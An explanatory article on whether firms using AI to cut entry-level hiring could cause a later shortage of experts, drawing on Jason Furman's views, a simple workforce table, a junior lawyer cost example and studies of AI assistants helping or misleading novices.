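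Furman believes that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did when he ran it. But he says he would not be who he is today without the work and mentorship he had as a junior. With only those ten, the council would produce much the same reports but train far fewer future advisers.

A shortage could take years to appear. Suppose 200 people enter a profession each year and spend five years as juniors, then 35 as seniors. If firms halve their intake and everyone stays until retirement, the numbers of juniors and seniors change as follows.

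| Years after firms halve their intake | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 7,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 6,500 |
| 20 | 500 | 5,500 |

For the first five years, firms save money and have as many experts as before. If they then notice that experts are getting scarce and resume hiring 200 juniors a year, the number of experts keeps falling for another five years.

Firms might let this happen even if they saw it coming. Suppose a junior lawyer costs $60,000 a year in salary and $10,000 in supervision, and does work worth $70,000. Training her costs the firm nothing overall. If AI makes the same work worth only $20,000, the firm loses $50,000 a year while she learns. It might accept that loss if she were certain to stay, but a rival could hire her as soon as she was trained, so each firm would prefer to let others do the training.

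Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta concluded in May 2026 that employers would eventually suffer if they automated away too many entry-level jobs, according to Fortune (2026). Their argument builds on the economist Kenneth Arrow's idea that much innovation and productivity growth comes from experience gained at work.

The hiring data fit the first half of the argument. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. If employers want experience but hire fewer people who could gain it, experts should become scarcer. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of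 job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. This drop is much smaller than the cut in the example above, and nobody has yet shown that it has caused a shortage of experts.

AI might also help beginners learn. SIEPR describes a study of a call centre in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems novices solved per hour by about 30%, while the most skilled staff gained nothing. Novices who handle more cases may gain experience faster. But the study measured how well they worked with the assistant, not how well they could work without it. Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee that beginners get hired, since the number of young customer service representatives has fallen anyway.

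People with little experience can also misuse AI's advice. In another study that SIEPR describes, researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant. The less skilled ones earned lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without it, because they tended to follow generic advice that did not suit their businesses, while better entrepreneurs picked out the advice that did. If checking AI's work takes this kind of judgement, firms will still need experts and a way to train them.

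Firms could redesign junior jobs around the work that AI can't do. Furman contrasts his old council, the Council of Economic Advisers, with the National Economic Council, another White House body, where junior staff spend much of their time running meetings and building support for policies. He thinks most of these junior staff are safer from AI than even some senior economists at his old council. A law firm could similarly take juniors to meet clients from their first month. They would learn to deal with people, but it is less clear that they would learn to spot a bad contract without having read hundreds of ordinary ones.

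There will be a shortage of experts only if demand for them holds up while supply falls. Some experts doubt that demand will hold up. Furman thinks AI threatens mathematicians more than people in many other disciplines, and has heard colleagues in several fields wonder whether their careers as active researchers will soon end. If AI can do senior work within ten years, firms that stopped training juniors will not need the experts they didn't train. A student entering the profession today has to bet on whether AI will be able to do senior work before a shortage develops.
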